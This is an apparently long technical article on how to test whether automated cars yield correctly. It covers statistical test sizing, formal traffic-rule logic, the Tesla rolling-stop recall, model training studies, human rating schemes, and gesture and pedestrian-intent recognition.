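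Koopman concludes in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a car must be able to detect a surprise and stay safe until someone works out what to do. It might stop and ask for remote assistance. This would reduce the harm from kinds of failure that nobody has seen, provided the car detects the surprise. But when the car is deciding whether to yield, stopping may itself be unnecessary yielding.

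### Starting with other evidence

The rule of three leaves out everything the tester knew before the test, such as that the car had passed thousands of simulations or had a separate safety system to prevent collisions. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) develops a way to include this evidence.

Their method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Normally an assessor has to specify the whole prior, and when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a goal, ε, for the failure rate, a confidence, θ, that the car already meets it, and the lowest rate that is physically believable. Many priors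 fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

If the test produces no failures, the worst prior has a simple form. It puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, and the rest on a rate just above *p*, the limit that the assessor wants to rule out. A car just above the limit is the hardest kind of bad car to catch. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p* is

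θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's problem, keeping the human death rate as the limit and setting a goal 100 times lower. An assessor who is initially 90% confident that the fleet meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is initially 10% confident needs 476 million. The formula implies that the method saves miles only if the initial confidence is about 50% or more.

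The same formula works for yielding. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 encounters and the goal is one in 100,000. A tester who starts with 90% confidence needs about 750 clean encounters instead of 3,000. If the situation occurs once every 10,000 miles, that is 7.5 million miles of driving instead of 30 million. A tester who starts with 10% confidence needs about 5,200 encounters.

Most of the final confidence in the favourable case comes from the prior. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car is 100 times better than necessary is already at least 90% sure that it is good enough, and the 750 encounters raise this only to 95%. An assessor who started out 95% sure that it was good enough would not need any test driving. With this method, much of the proof therefore has to come from the evidence behind the prior instead of the road test.

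Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simulations, or from a safety system that is separate from the learned parts of the car and simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. But they call justifying strong enough priors for driverless cars "an unsolved problem". Justifying them is probably harder for yielding than for avoiding collisions. A simple system can check that the planned path stays clear of every object the car has detected, but it can't check whether the driver of the red car was waving to the automated car or to the pedestrian.

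Failures also add many miles to the driving this method requires. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet with 43 deaths and a claim that its death rate was at least 20% below the human rate. The conservative method needed 78.9 billion miles to support the claim, even with 90% initial confidence, compared with about 5 billion under RAND's approach. Failure-free driving alone also cannot support a claim stronger than the original goal, because the assessor has given no evidence that the failure rate might be any lower.

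### When encounters are not independent

RAND's calculation and the conservative Bayesian method both treat trials as independent. Trials of yielding often aren't, because a car that drives in one area passes through the same junctions repeatedly.

Suppose the 3,000 clean encounters consist of 100 passes through each of 30 junctions. If failures come only from fixed features of a junction, such as a hedge that hides the cross street, the car will fail on every pass or on none. The last 99 passes through each junction then add nothing, so the tester has only 30 independent trials. By the rule of three, the car could still fail at about one junction in ten. If failures come only from the behaviour of other people, who change from one pass to the next, the 3,000 encounters may be close to independent. In practice both will matter, so 100 passes through one junction are worth more than one trial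 but fewer than 100.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that covers the ground between these extremes. As well as the overall failure rate *p*, it has a number λ, the chance that one failure is immediately followed by another. If λ equals *p*, the trials are independent. If λ is higher, failures come in clusters. The chance of *n* clean trials is

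(1 − *p*)[1 − (1 − λ)*p*/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ⁻¹

For small *p*, the number of clean encounters needed is now roughly 3/[*p*(1 − λ)]. To show fewer than one failure in 1,000, the tester needs about 6,000 clean encounters if λ is 50%, and about 30,000 if it is 90%. With λ at 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average, with long clean stretches between them. A car that fails once in 1,000 encounters overall would then have a 74% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, instead of 5%.

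A record with no failures can't show how strongly failures cluster. Salako and Zhao therefore ask assessors how confident they are that the trials are independent, then calculate the worst case consistent with that answer. In their example, a safety system for a nuclear power plant, they found that simply assuming independence could make the results "extremely optimistic".

Testers can reduce the problem by spreading encounters over many junctions, times of day and groups of road users, and by reporting how many different junctions the car passed through. They also have to decide what counts as one trial. Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow the car's planned movement or intervene, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They count each decision as a trial, but accept that the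 trials' independence is "only approximate, at best". In their invented log, the monitor makes six decisions in a row as the distance to an object falls from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. In a test of yielding, all six decisions would count as one encounter, just as repeated frames of one stop sign do.

The log must also record which kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious. For yielding, a false alarm means yielding unnecessarily, and a missed danger means failing to yield. If the log combines them, a car that twice waits too long gets the same record as one that twice pulls out in front of a cyclist.

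## Deciding whether the car yielded correctly

Before testers can count failures to yield and unnecessary yielding, they have to decide, for each encounter, whether the car should have gone. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem, which is the difficulty of finding a rule or a person that can reliably tell correct behaviour from incorrect. A clearer image usually resolves a labeller's doubt about a stop sign, but two experienced drivers can disagree about whose turn it was at a junction even when a recording shows exactly where everyone was.

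A tester can't tell from the outcome alone whether the car yielded correctly. A failure to yield often ends without a crash, and a car that does everything right may still be hit by someone who runs a stop sign.

### What the law leaves open

Traffic law is the obvious place to look for the right answer. American states write their own, often following a model law called the Uniform Vehicle Code, so the same phrases recur. Florida's statute, published by the Florida Senate, requires a driver who has stopped at a stop sign to yield to any vehicle that is already in the junction or is approaching so closely that it would be an "immediate hazard" during the crossing. Utah's code, from the Utah Legislature, has the same test. California's, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21802*, adds that the driver must keep yielding until it is possible to go with "reasonable safety". Illinois's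 law on left turns, reproduced in Justia's *ARTICLE IX. RIGHT-OF-WAY*, allows the driver to go when a "safe interval" occurs.

None of these phrases includes a number. Suppose an automated car needs five seconds to cross a street, and another car is 80 metres away, approaching at 30 miles per hour. If the other car holds its speed, it will arrive in about six seconds, one second after the automated car has finished crossing. One examiner might see no hazard, because the cars never come close to touching. Another might point out that most drivers would brake if a car crossed in front of them with a second to spare.

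Under California law, once a driver has yielded as required and starts to cross, approaching drivers must yield to that driver. If an approaching car brakes, the automated car may have failed to yield, or the other driver may have been correctly yielding to it. To tell which, the tester must still answer the original question of whether the approaching car was an immediate hazard when the automated car set off.

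Many other countries follow the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which defines giving way as not going if this might force others to change speed or direction abruptly. A tester can measure how hard the other car braked, but still has to decide how much braking is abrupt.

These tests of hazard apply at junctions where some of the traffic doesn't have to stop. California's section 21802 doesn't apply where every approach has a stop sign, and Florida has a separate rule for four-way stops, under which the first vehicle to stop goes first. Applying that rule takes less judgement, though the tester must still decide when a car that slowed to a crawl counts as having stopped.

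### A right-of-way rule in temporal logic

To mark thousands of test runs automatically, engineers have to replace phrases like "immediate hazard" with measurements. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) reviewed earlier attempts to do this in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* and found no comprehensive set of formal traffic rules. An early study of motorway driving, based on the Vienna Convention, analysed the rules in detail but gave no concrete formula for right of way.

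*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) sets out rules for junctions. It starts from the German traffic regulations and makes them more precise using court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers. It expresses the rules in metric temporal logic, which combines true-or-false statements with operators for time. G φ means that φ is true from now on, and F[0, *t*] φ means that φ is true at some point in the next *t* seconds. The other symbols are ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "if … then".

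Their priority rule covers many combinations of turns. In one of them, the automated car *e* is turning left and another car *o*, coming from a side road to the left or right, is going straight on and has priority. With the names shortened, the rule is

G[(left(*e*) ∧ straight(*o*) ∧ priority(*o*, *e*) ∧ ¬oncoming(*o*, *e*)) ⇒ (G safe(*e*, *o*) ∨ ¬inside(*e*))]

In words, whenever this situation arises, the automated car must either stay out of the junction or avoid endangering the other car from then on. Most of the work is in the definition of "safe":

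safe(*e*, *o*) = [conflict(*e*, *o*) ⇒ (¬brake(*e*, *o*) ∧ ¬F[0, 1 s] conflict(*o*, *e*))] ∧ [conflict(*o*, *e*) ⇒ ¬F[0, 0.5 s] conflict(*e*, *o*)]

Here conflict(*e*, *o*) means that the automated car is in the part of the junction that the other car's path runs through, and brake(*e*, *o*) means that the automated car makes the other car brake. While the automated car is in the other car's path, it must not make the other car brake, and the other car must be more than one second from the place where their paths cross. If the other car reaches that place first, the automated car must wait another half-second before entering its path.

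Maierhofer and colleagues chose the one-second and half-second values themselves. They also had to define when the automated car has made another car brake. In their tests, it has done so if the other car is within 15 metres of it and slowing by at least 1 metre per second squared, a threshold that gentle braking can meet.

These choices can produce odd verdicts. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 13.4 metres in a second, so the automated car could leave the other car's path when that car was only 14 metres away and still pass, as long as the other driver didn't brake. If a more nervous driver braked, the same manoeuvre would fail. But if the other driver saw the automated car early, braked firmly from 40 metres away and stopped 16 metres short, the automated car would pass, even though it had made a driver with priority stop completely.

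A separate rule for stop signs requires the car to stand still for three seconds, less than a metre from the stop line. Speeds of up to 0.1 metres per second count as standing still, to allow for measurement error. The three-second minimum is again a choice, and a driver who stops completely for two seconds at an empty junction breaks the rule.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked the rules against recordings of traffic at two German junctions. Almost all the drivers met the priority rule, and about 90% met the stop rule. That 90% includes cars that never passed a stop sign, which meet the rule automatically. Most of the cars were in this group, so more than a fifth of the drivers who did pass a stop sign must have broken the rule. Some rolled through slowly, while others stopped on the line or just beyond it.

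The rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and assume that the car has a clear view of the junction. They would also need changing for an American four-way stop, because the German rule gives the turn to the vehicle on the right when two have equal priority, no matter which arrived first. If cars arrive from all four directions at once, each has another on its right and the rule gives no order. Two yielding rules can also conflict, as they may at a school bus, and then someone has to decide which takes priority.

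### Right of way is given, not taken

A car with the right of way can still be wrong to go. This idea is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presented RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. They wanted a standard of responsible behaviour that engineers could prove a car meets. They did not aim for absolute safety, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it.

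One of the RSS rules is "Right-of-way is given, not taken." At the four-way stop, it may be the automated car's turn when the grey car creeps into the junction. The grey car's driver is in the wrong, but the automated car should still wait if that driver isn't going to give way. A tester who applies this rule can't specify in advance the order in which the cars should go, because it depends on what the other driver does at the last moment.

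RSS also discourages excessive caution. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists a rule that a car changing lanes should not wait forever for a perfect gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had argued that a car which never affected anyone else would confuse other drivers and block traffic. On this view, making another driver slow down a little is a normal part of driving, so a junction rule that fails the car whenever someone nearby slows at 1 metre per second squared may be too strict.

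RSS is incomplete as a test oracle, though. Its principles are informal, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that engineers must turn them into exact conditions for each kind of situation. *A Deontic Logic Analysis* sets aside two of the rules as too vague to formalise. One is to be careful where visibility is limited, and the other is to avoid any accident the car can avoid without causing another. Maierhofer and colleagues object that the RSS rules aren't based on any country's law.

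*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) criticises RSS for not defining right of way or specifying when it passes from one road user to another. This is the most serious gap for yielding. The paper proposes that, where there is no more specific rule, most drivers give way to whoever can occupy the disputed space faster and more easily. This may describe real traffic well, but it would be a poor test criterion, since a car could earn the right of way by pushing in.

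*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. If so, the same manoeuvre could be correct in one city and wrong in another, and testers would have to find out what local people accept because mathematics alone could not settle the question.

### When drivers and the law disagree

Human drivers often break the law, as some did at the two German junctions. Testers could avoid many of these choices by treating normal human driving as correct, but they might then count illegal driving as correct.

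In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" feature to a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the American road safety regulator, the feature let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It worked only if the driver had switched it on, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car came to a full stop.

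Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 cars and removed the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature.

These cars rolled through only when there seemed to be nobody to yield to, so a tester who looked only at yielding would probably have passed them. Judged by the law, they would have failed every time. They were recalled even though many human drivers do the same thing. A full stop also gives the car more time to notice a cyclist it has missed, which matters because the feature depended on the car having detected everyone nearby.

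In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same driver-assistance software. Fortune (2023) reported that the notice's examples of unsafe behaviour again included failing to stop completely. A learned model can also learn to do this by imitating human drivers, and then engineers have no setting to switch off.

### Counting both kinds of error

Whatever standard testers choose, they need to count unnecessary yielding as well as failures to yield. Suppose a car should wait in 80 of 100 encounters and go in the other 20. If it always waits, it never fails to yield and makes the right choice 80% of the time. Only a separate count of unnecessary yielding shows that it made the wrong choice every time it should have gone.

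Unnecessary yielding is often harder to identify than a failure to yield. A car that slows near a parked van may be slowing for no reason, or it may be sensibly allowing for someone stepping out from behind the van. One way to tell is to rerun the scene without the reason to yield.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with three publicly available driving models. Two of them, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, build on models that process images and text together, and the third, LAW, does not. The researchers reconstructed real streets in three dimensions from recorded drives, then inserted pedestrians, vehicles and signs. After each round of training, they tested the model on a separate set of scenes and made more training scenes of the kinds it had failed.

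In the first task, a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked vehicle. Each of the 200 test scenes had a matching control scene with the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. The researchers stopped each scene at set moments and had the model plan a path for the next few seconds. The main score, the collision-free rate, was the share of paths that would have missed the pedestrian, counting only those planned around the time the pedestrian appeared.

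Over five rounds of training, AutoVLA's collision-free rate rose from 0.261 to 0.579, and ReCogDrive's rose from 0.390 to 0.765. Luo and colleagues also scored each stage of the response separately: slowing before the parked vehicle, braking once the pedestrian appears, staying stopped, and moving off again. Most of the improvement came from slowing earlier. The share of scene pairs in which the model clearly planned to brake for the pedestrian rose only from 4.5% to 18.5% for ReCogDrive and from 9% to 11.5% for AutoVLA. The models had mostly learned to slow down near parked vehicles, which is sensible, but had learned much less about reacting to people.

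The control scenes were also essential in training. When Luo and colleagues left them out of ReCogDrive's training data, the model reached a collision-free rate of 0.944, compared with 0.751 for the version trained with them, but it did so by braking indiscriminately. In the control scenes, it planned to cover only 22% of the distance it should have, compared with 67% for the other version.

The rate of unnecessary braking barely showed the problem. It rose from 0.3% to 5.0% of plans, still below the 10% limit the researchers used to choose which version of a model to keep. The measure covered only the first half-second of each planned path, so it missed plans that slowed down later. A test for unnecessary yielding can therefore miss it if the definition is too narrow.

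LAW is an even clearer example. Before the extra training, its collision-free rate was 0.967, higher than either other model reached on the same simulated test scenes, but it braked unnecessarily in every control scene. When it drove the scenes in a simulator, it hit nobody but never got past the place where the pedestrian crossed.

AutoVLA's planned paths improved after training, but when the simulator moved the car along them, the car hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, up from 35.6%. Two further rounds of training in the simulator brought this down to 12.3%.

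Luo and colleagues also put ReCogDrive in a real van and pulled a child-sized dummy across its path. A run succeeded if the safety driver didn't have to brake. One run out of five succeeded before training, four out of five afterwards, and two out of five after the further training in the simulator. With so few runs, these differences may be luck. If the original and the first retrained version were equally good, and five of their ten runs succeeded, the retrained version would still succeed in at least four of its five runs about one time in ten.

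### Stopping is not the same as yielding

The study's second task involved stop signs. Luo and colleagues used only two-way stops, where cross traffic has no stop sign and always has priority. This removes much of the oracle problem, because nobody has to work out who arrived first. It also makes it reasonable to script the other cars' movements in advance. In the control scenes, the stop sign was for the other road, so the automated car was supposed to keep going.

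The researchers again scored each stage separately. A model stopped correctly if its planned path included a full second of near-standstill, no more than 30 centimetres past the line and not too far before it. It yielded correctly if, once stopped, it planned to move forward by no more than a metre until the last crossing car had gone. These are the results for the models trained directly on this task, before training and after four rounds:

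| Measure | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Stops before the line | 0.100 → 0.897 | 0.000 → 0.667 |
| Yields to crossing cars | 0.461 → 0.984 | 0.588 → 0.592 |
| Moves off afterwards | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Planned path hits a crossing car | 0.101 → 0.000 | 0.022 → 0.000 |
| Brakes unnecessarily in control scenes | 0.064 → 0.036 | 0.000 → 0.000 |

AutoVLA learned both to stop and to yield. ReCogDrive learned to stop much more often, but its yielding hardly changed. A test that measured only stopping would not have shown this. Counting collisions would not have shown it either, because none of ReCogDrive's planned paths hit a crossing car by the end.

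It is less clear how bad ReCogDrive's yielding was, because the published scores don't separate different kinds of failure. A plan to creep forward by 1.2 metres fails the test, and so does a plan to pull out just behind one car and in front of the next. Creeping forward could be an ordinary way to show other drivers that the car is waiting to go, while pulling out between two cars could frighten another driver.

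Researchers also have to choose what counts as a stop. Luo and colleagues produced training examples with a rule-based driver that waited at the line for two seconds when there was no cross traffic. That driver would have failed the three-second rule that Maierhofer and colleagues used.

The test set contained 248 events from only seven junctions. At five of these, the stop sign was for the other road, so all the scenes in which the car had to stop came from the remaining two. Events that share a junction and an approach aren't independent, so Luo and colleagues counted ten independent approaches to these two junctions and averaged the stopping score over them. A single approach could therefore change the score by 0.1. ReCogDrive's score also fell from 0.659 after the second round to 0.457 after the third, then rose to 0.667. The improvement from zero is too large to be measurement noise,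 but the results are weak evidence of how often either model would stop at a junction with a different layout.

Learning one kind of yielding also affected the other. When Luo and colleagues started with models already trained on pedestrians, stopping scores reached only 0.599 for AutoVLA and 0.358 for ReCogDrive. The models' collision-free rates with pedestrians fell slightly, by 0.010 and 0.032 respectively.

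### Asking people to judge

If a situation is too unusual for a formula, a tester can ask people to judge it. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset that works this way. It contains 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, including complicated interactions at stop signs and workers directing traffic.

A common way to score a planned path is to measure its average distance from the path that the recorded car took. This assumes that only one path was right. If the recorded driver waited at a junction but could equally well have gone, a model that plans to go gets a bad score even though its decision was also good.

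Xu and colleagues instead had trained raters compare several paths. The raters first found the moment when the car had to decide what to do. A prediction model then generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrowed these down to about a dozen varied ones. The raters chose three, including at least one good one, and scored each out of 10. They took off two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They could take off more if a path had several faults.

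The raters therefore checked for both failures to yield and unnecessary yielding, but the final score doesn't distinguish between them. Under the standard deductions, a path with one near miss scores 8, and so does a path that brakes unnecessarily and then hesitates. Both are above 6, the minimum for a path to count as safe and feasible.

To score a new model, the software compares its planned path with the three rated ones after three seconds and after five. If the planned path is close enough to a rated path, it gets that path's full score, *s*. Otherwise, the score is

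*s* × 0.1^(*d* − 1)

where *d* is the distance between the two paths divided by the distance allowed. The software calculates *d* separately for distance along the path and distance to the side, and uses the larger. It takes the best result from the three rated paths, averages the results for three and five seconds, and raises any final score below 4 to 4. A model that turns right when all three rated paths turn left still gets 4 out of 10.

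The allowed distances are generous for a car waiting at a junction. At low speed, a planned path can be up to 2 metres ahead of the rated path after three seconds and 3.6 metres ahead after five. Suppose the car has stopped half a metre before the line and the raters' best path is to stay there. A model could plan to creep forward 3.5 metres over the next five seconds, ending three metres past the line, and still get full marks. Luo and colleagues would count anything over a metre as a failure to yield.

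The raters' scores do at least measure something different from distance to the recorded path. Across 19 models submitted to a public competition, the two measures were only weakly related, and one of the best models on distance had one of the lower scores based on the raters' paths.

Raters also have more information than the car did, because they can play the recording forward to see how each path would fit with what the other road users did next. If the grey car at the four-way stop stayed where it was, going first looks safe in hindsight, but the automated car had to decide without that information. The recording also can't show how the grey car's driver would have responded to a different choice.

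Xu and colleagues don't report how often their raters agreed with one another, which would be a direct measure of how serious the oracle problem is. The simple percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose that two raters each judge 100 encounters and each decide that the car should wait in 80 of them. Even if they chose at random, they would agree in about 68. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

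κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agreed in 80 encounters, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Random disagreements like these largely cancel out when a tester averages over hundreds of encounters, but shared preferences remain. If most raters prefer caution, the scores will favour cars that wait too long.

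## Recognising gestures, emergency vehicles and other people's intentions

At the four-way stop, the automated car had to determine who was waving to whom and who was about to move before it could apply any rule. Maierhofer and colleagues left police signals out of their junction rules, but a car that works in a city will eventually meet an officer directing traffic.

Interpreting people's gestures and intentions is a different task from finding a stop sign. A photograph of someone in the road with a raised palm may show an order to stop, a greeting to a friend, or one instant of a gesture waving the car on. It may also not show whom the gesture is for. A pedestrian standing at the kerb is harder still to interpret, because the system has to predict whether they will cross, and they may not have decided yet. Cameras and lidar don't record intentions, so the system has to infer them from posture,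 movement and surroundings.

*Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) distinguishes between self-intention, what a person means to do, and cross-intention, what the person wants someone else to do. For example, a pedestrian about to step off the kerb has a self-intention, while an officer's raised palm expresses a cross-intention.

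### Traffic directed by hand

In 2017, Foretellix's *Verifying interactions between AVs and people* quoted the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng as saying that no autonomous car could reliably tell whether a construction worker was signalling it to stop or go. Data for testing this are still scarce. The Traffic Control Gesture dataset has 250 sequences, but they contain only three-dimensional body skeletons, so it can't be used to test a model that works from camera images.

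Bossen and colleagues therefore filmed two collections of their own. For Acted Traffic Gestures, an actor stood one to two metres from a camera, in front of a white wall, and performed eight gestures lasting one to four seconds each. The eight included simple commands such as "reverse" and "follow", and two that signal the car to stop and other vehicles to go. For the other collection, the researchers drove around a town during a bicycle race and filmed police officers directing traffic. They published these 18 videos without labels, so only the acted gestures came with correct answers.

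The labeller of the acted videos knew which gesture the researchers had asked for. A labeller of real street footage has to infer what the officer meant, perhaps from what the drivers did next.

The researchers cut the acted videos into 62 eight-frame segments, each about a quarter of a second long, and asked three vision-language models to sort them into nine classes. None of the models was trained for the task. For comparison, other licensed drivers described the gestures, and the researchers sorted these descriptions into the same classes. The F1 score in the table is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over the classes.

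| Source of the answers | Accuracy | F1 | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed drivers | 0.72 | 0.70 | Similar gestures, such as "forward" and "follow", were hard to tell apart |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.52 | 0.39 | Took "reverse" for "stop" and "left" for "forward" |
| Qwen2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | Answered "stop" 56 times out of 62 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.15 | 0.14 | Answered "hail" 53 times out of 62 |

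If a third of the segments showed a stop gesture, a model that always answered "stop" would get almost exactly the same scores as Qwen2. A car that relied on Qwen2 would obey most orders to stop, but it would stay stopped when the officer waved it on.

The drivers themselves scored low, even though they had seen the whole videos and knew their titles. One of them described part of "reverse" as a signal to stop or slow down. Bossen and colleagues suspect that eight frames are too few, since a gesture can last several seconds. But longer clips didn't help the models. Given the whole "reverse" video, VideoLLaMA2 still answered "stop", and Qwen2 suggested the person might be saying hello or goodbye.

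The researchers also scored how closely free descriptions matched the labeller's wording, with 1 meaning identical. The drivers averaged 0.54 and the models between 0.44 and 0.50. This measure is not much use as a test, because it barely separates people from models that mistake "reverse" for "hello".

The 62 segments add up to about 17 seconds of film of one person, so the exact scores mean little. The models were also small enough to run on a single graphics card, and stronger ones have come out since. But the actor was much closer and easier to see than an officer at a busy junction. Nobody else was in the room, so the test couldn't measure whether a model can tell which of several drivers an officer is addressing.

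### Emergency vehicles

An ambulance needs other traffic to make way only while it is answering a call. A self-driving car must detect whether the lights and siren are on and predict where the ambulance is heading and whether the car is in its way. A still image is poor evidence for all of this, because flashing lights are dark in some frames and a parked ambulance looks much like a moving one. A microphone may pick up the siren before the ambulance is visible to any camera, but buildings reflect sound, so the siren can seem to come from the wrong street.

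General driving datasets offer little help. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of protecting driver-assistance systems from the effects of emergency lighting, reports that the 100,000-image BDD100K dataset lacks night-time pictures of active emergency lights. The researchers added artificial lights to about 27,500 night-time images, some in random places such as trees or the ground, to imitate an attacker. That suits a security study, but a system can't learn from randomly placed lights whether an ambulance is coming.

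Other researchers have collected images specifically of emergency vehicles. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) describes a set taken from Google Images. It assumes an equal distribution because the real proportions vary from place to place. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) comes closer to what a car needs, introducing a dataset of active blue lights in real traffic and a system that uses several cameras around the car to estimate the emergency vehicle's angle of approach.

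Knowing which direction an emergency vehicle is coming from isn't enough to determine what the car should do. An ambulance coming up from behind may turn off before it reaches the car, and pulling over in a narrow street may block the ambulance. Testing the car's response therefore requires whole encounters, which *SIREN-Bench* (2026) aims to generate and evaluate.

### Pedestrians who may or may not cross

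Researchers have far more data on pedestrians. Much of their work uses two older datasets from the same research group: Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD), from 2017, and its successor, Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE). JAAD has 346 video clips. PIE has almost ten times as many frames and covers 1,842 pedestrians, but all its footage shows Toronto in clear weather.

Researchers still use both. In the usual test, which *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) uses, a model receives 16 frames (0.53 seconds) of video of a pedestrian and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later.

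The score depends heavily on which pedestrians are in the test. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) describes two versions of JAAD. The smaller has 686 pedestrians, most of them crossing or about to cross. The full version adds about 2,100 who are away from the road and don't cross. On the full version, a model that always answers "won't cross" would therefore be right for at least 75% of pedestrians.

A more basic problem is that the crossing label in both datasets records only whether someone saw the pedestrian cross in front of the recording car (*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, 2024). A pedestrian who waited for the car to pass and then crossed behind it counts as not crossing.

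The recording car may therefore have influenced the label. Suppose 100 people at the kerb all want to cross. The car slows for 40 of them, who cross, and drives past the other 60, who wait. The labels show 40 people crossing and 60 not crossing, although all 100 had the same intention. *A low complexity contextual stacked ensemble-learning approach for pedestrian intent prediction* (2024) found that pedestrians labelled "not crossing" were more likely to clear the path, which is itself a response to the car.

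A model trained on such labels may partly learn to predict what the human driver did, more easily if its inputs include the car's speed, which PIE records in detail. A driver who notices someone about to step out starts to brake, so the braking predicts the crossing. A driverless car has no human driver to brake first. A model that has learned this shortcut could predict that a pedestrian will wait because the car hasn't slowed, and the car would then keep its speed because of that prediction.

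PIE also has separate intention labels, which avoid part of this problem. People watched short clips and judged whether each pedestrian wanted to cross, and their answers were averaged into a number between 0 and 1. *Diving Deeper* divides this range into thirds for no intention, unsure and intention to cross. These labels measure how a pedestrian looked to observers, who could be wrong about what the pedestrian intended, but this is probably the most that anyone can get from a recording.

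*Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) adds reasons to the labels. Five professional annotators watched the videos of all 1,842 pedestrians and explained each one's apparent intention, for example that the pedestrian had made a hand gesture asking the car to slow down. Bossen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that pedestrians use explicit signals like this in only 2.7% of crossings, so a car usually has to rely on posture and movement alone.

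Some labels may not even record correctly what happened. *Pedestrian intention prediction in Adverse Weather Conditions with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) reports that different models kept failing on the same JAAD clips. In one of them, a man walks straight across the car's path, but under the clip's label, predicting that he will cross is an error.

Newer models are still scored against the old labels. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the smaller version of JAAD, with no training on the task. The model therefore couldn't learn the recorded drivers' habits from the clips, but its score still depends on what each pedestrian did in front of a particular human driver.

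### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a hand signal meant for the car appears in one of every 10,000 frames. A detector catches 99% of the frames with a signal and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million frames, 100 contain the signal and 999,900 don't, so the detector produces

real alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

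At ten frames a second, a detector that gives a false alarm on one frame in 100 would give one every ten seconds on average. About 99 of every 100 alarms on the road would be false because the signal is so rare there. If half the images in a test set contained the signal, 99 of every 100 alarms from the same detector would be correct. This is the base-rate problem. For even half the alarms on the road to be real, engineers would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about one frame in 10,000.

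Vision-language models can report gestures that nobody made. In an informal trial, Bossen and colleagues showed ChatGPT-4o a picture of a girl walking in front of the car with her arms at her sides, and it described her as raising one arm to wave or point.

Tracking over several frames greatly reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. Suppose the car responds only to three alarms in a row. The chance of three false alarms together is 0.01³, or one in a million, while the chance of catching a real signal in all three frames is 0.99³, or about 97%. If 100 of a million groups of three frames contain the signal, the car gets about 97 real alarms and one false one.

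On the road, many errors will last longer than three frames. A worker waving to a colleague can look throughout the wave like a worker waving to the car. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms come from sources like this, which cause a false detection in every frame. These sources affect 0.1% of the groups, so even with tracking they cause about 1,000 false alarms for every 97 real ones, which means more than 90% of the alarms are false.

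Waiting for more frames also takes time, and at 25 miles per hour a car travels about 11 metres every second. After a doubtful alarm, the car could slow slightly while it gathers more evidence, such as whether the person is in uniform or other drivers are obeying them. If it does this too often, it will repeatedly yield when it doesn't need to.

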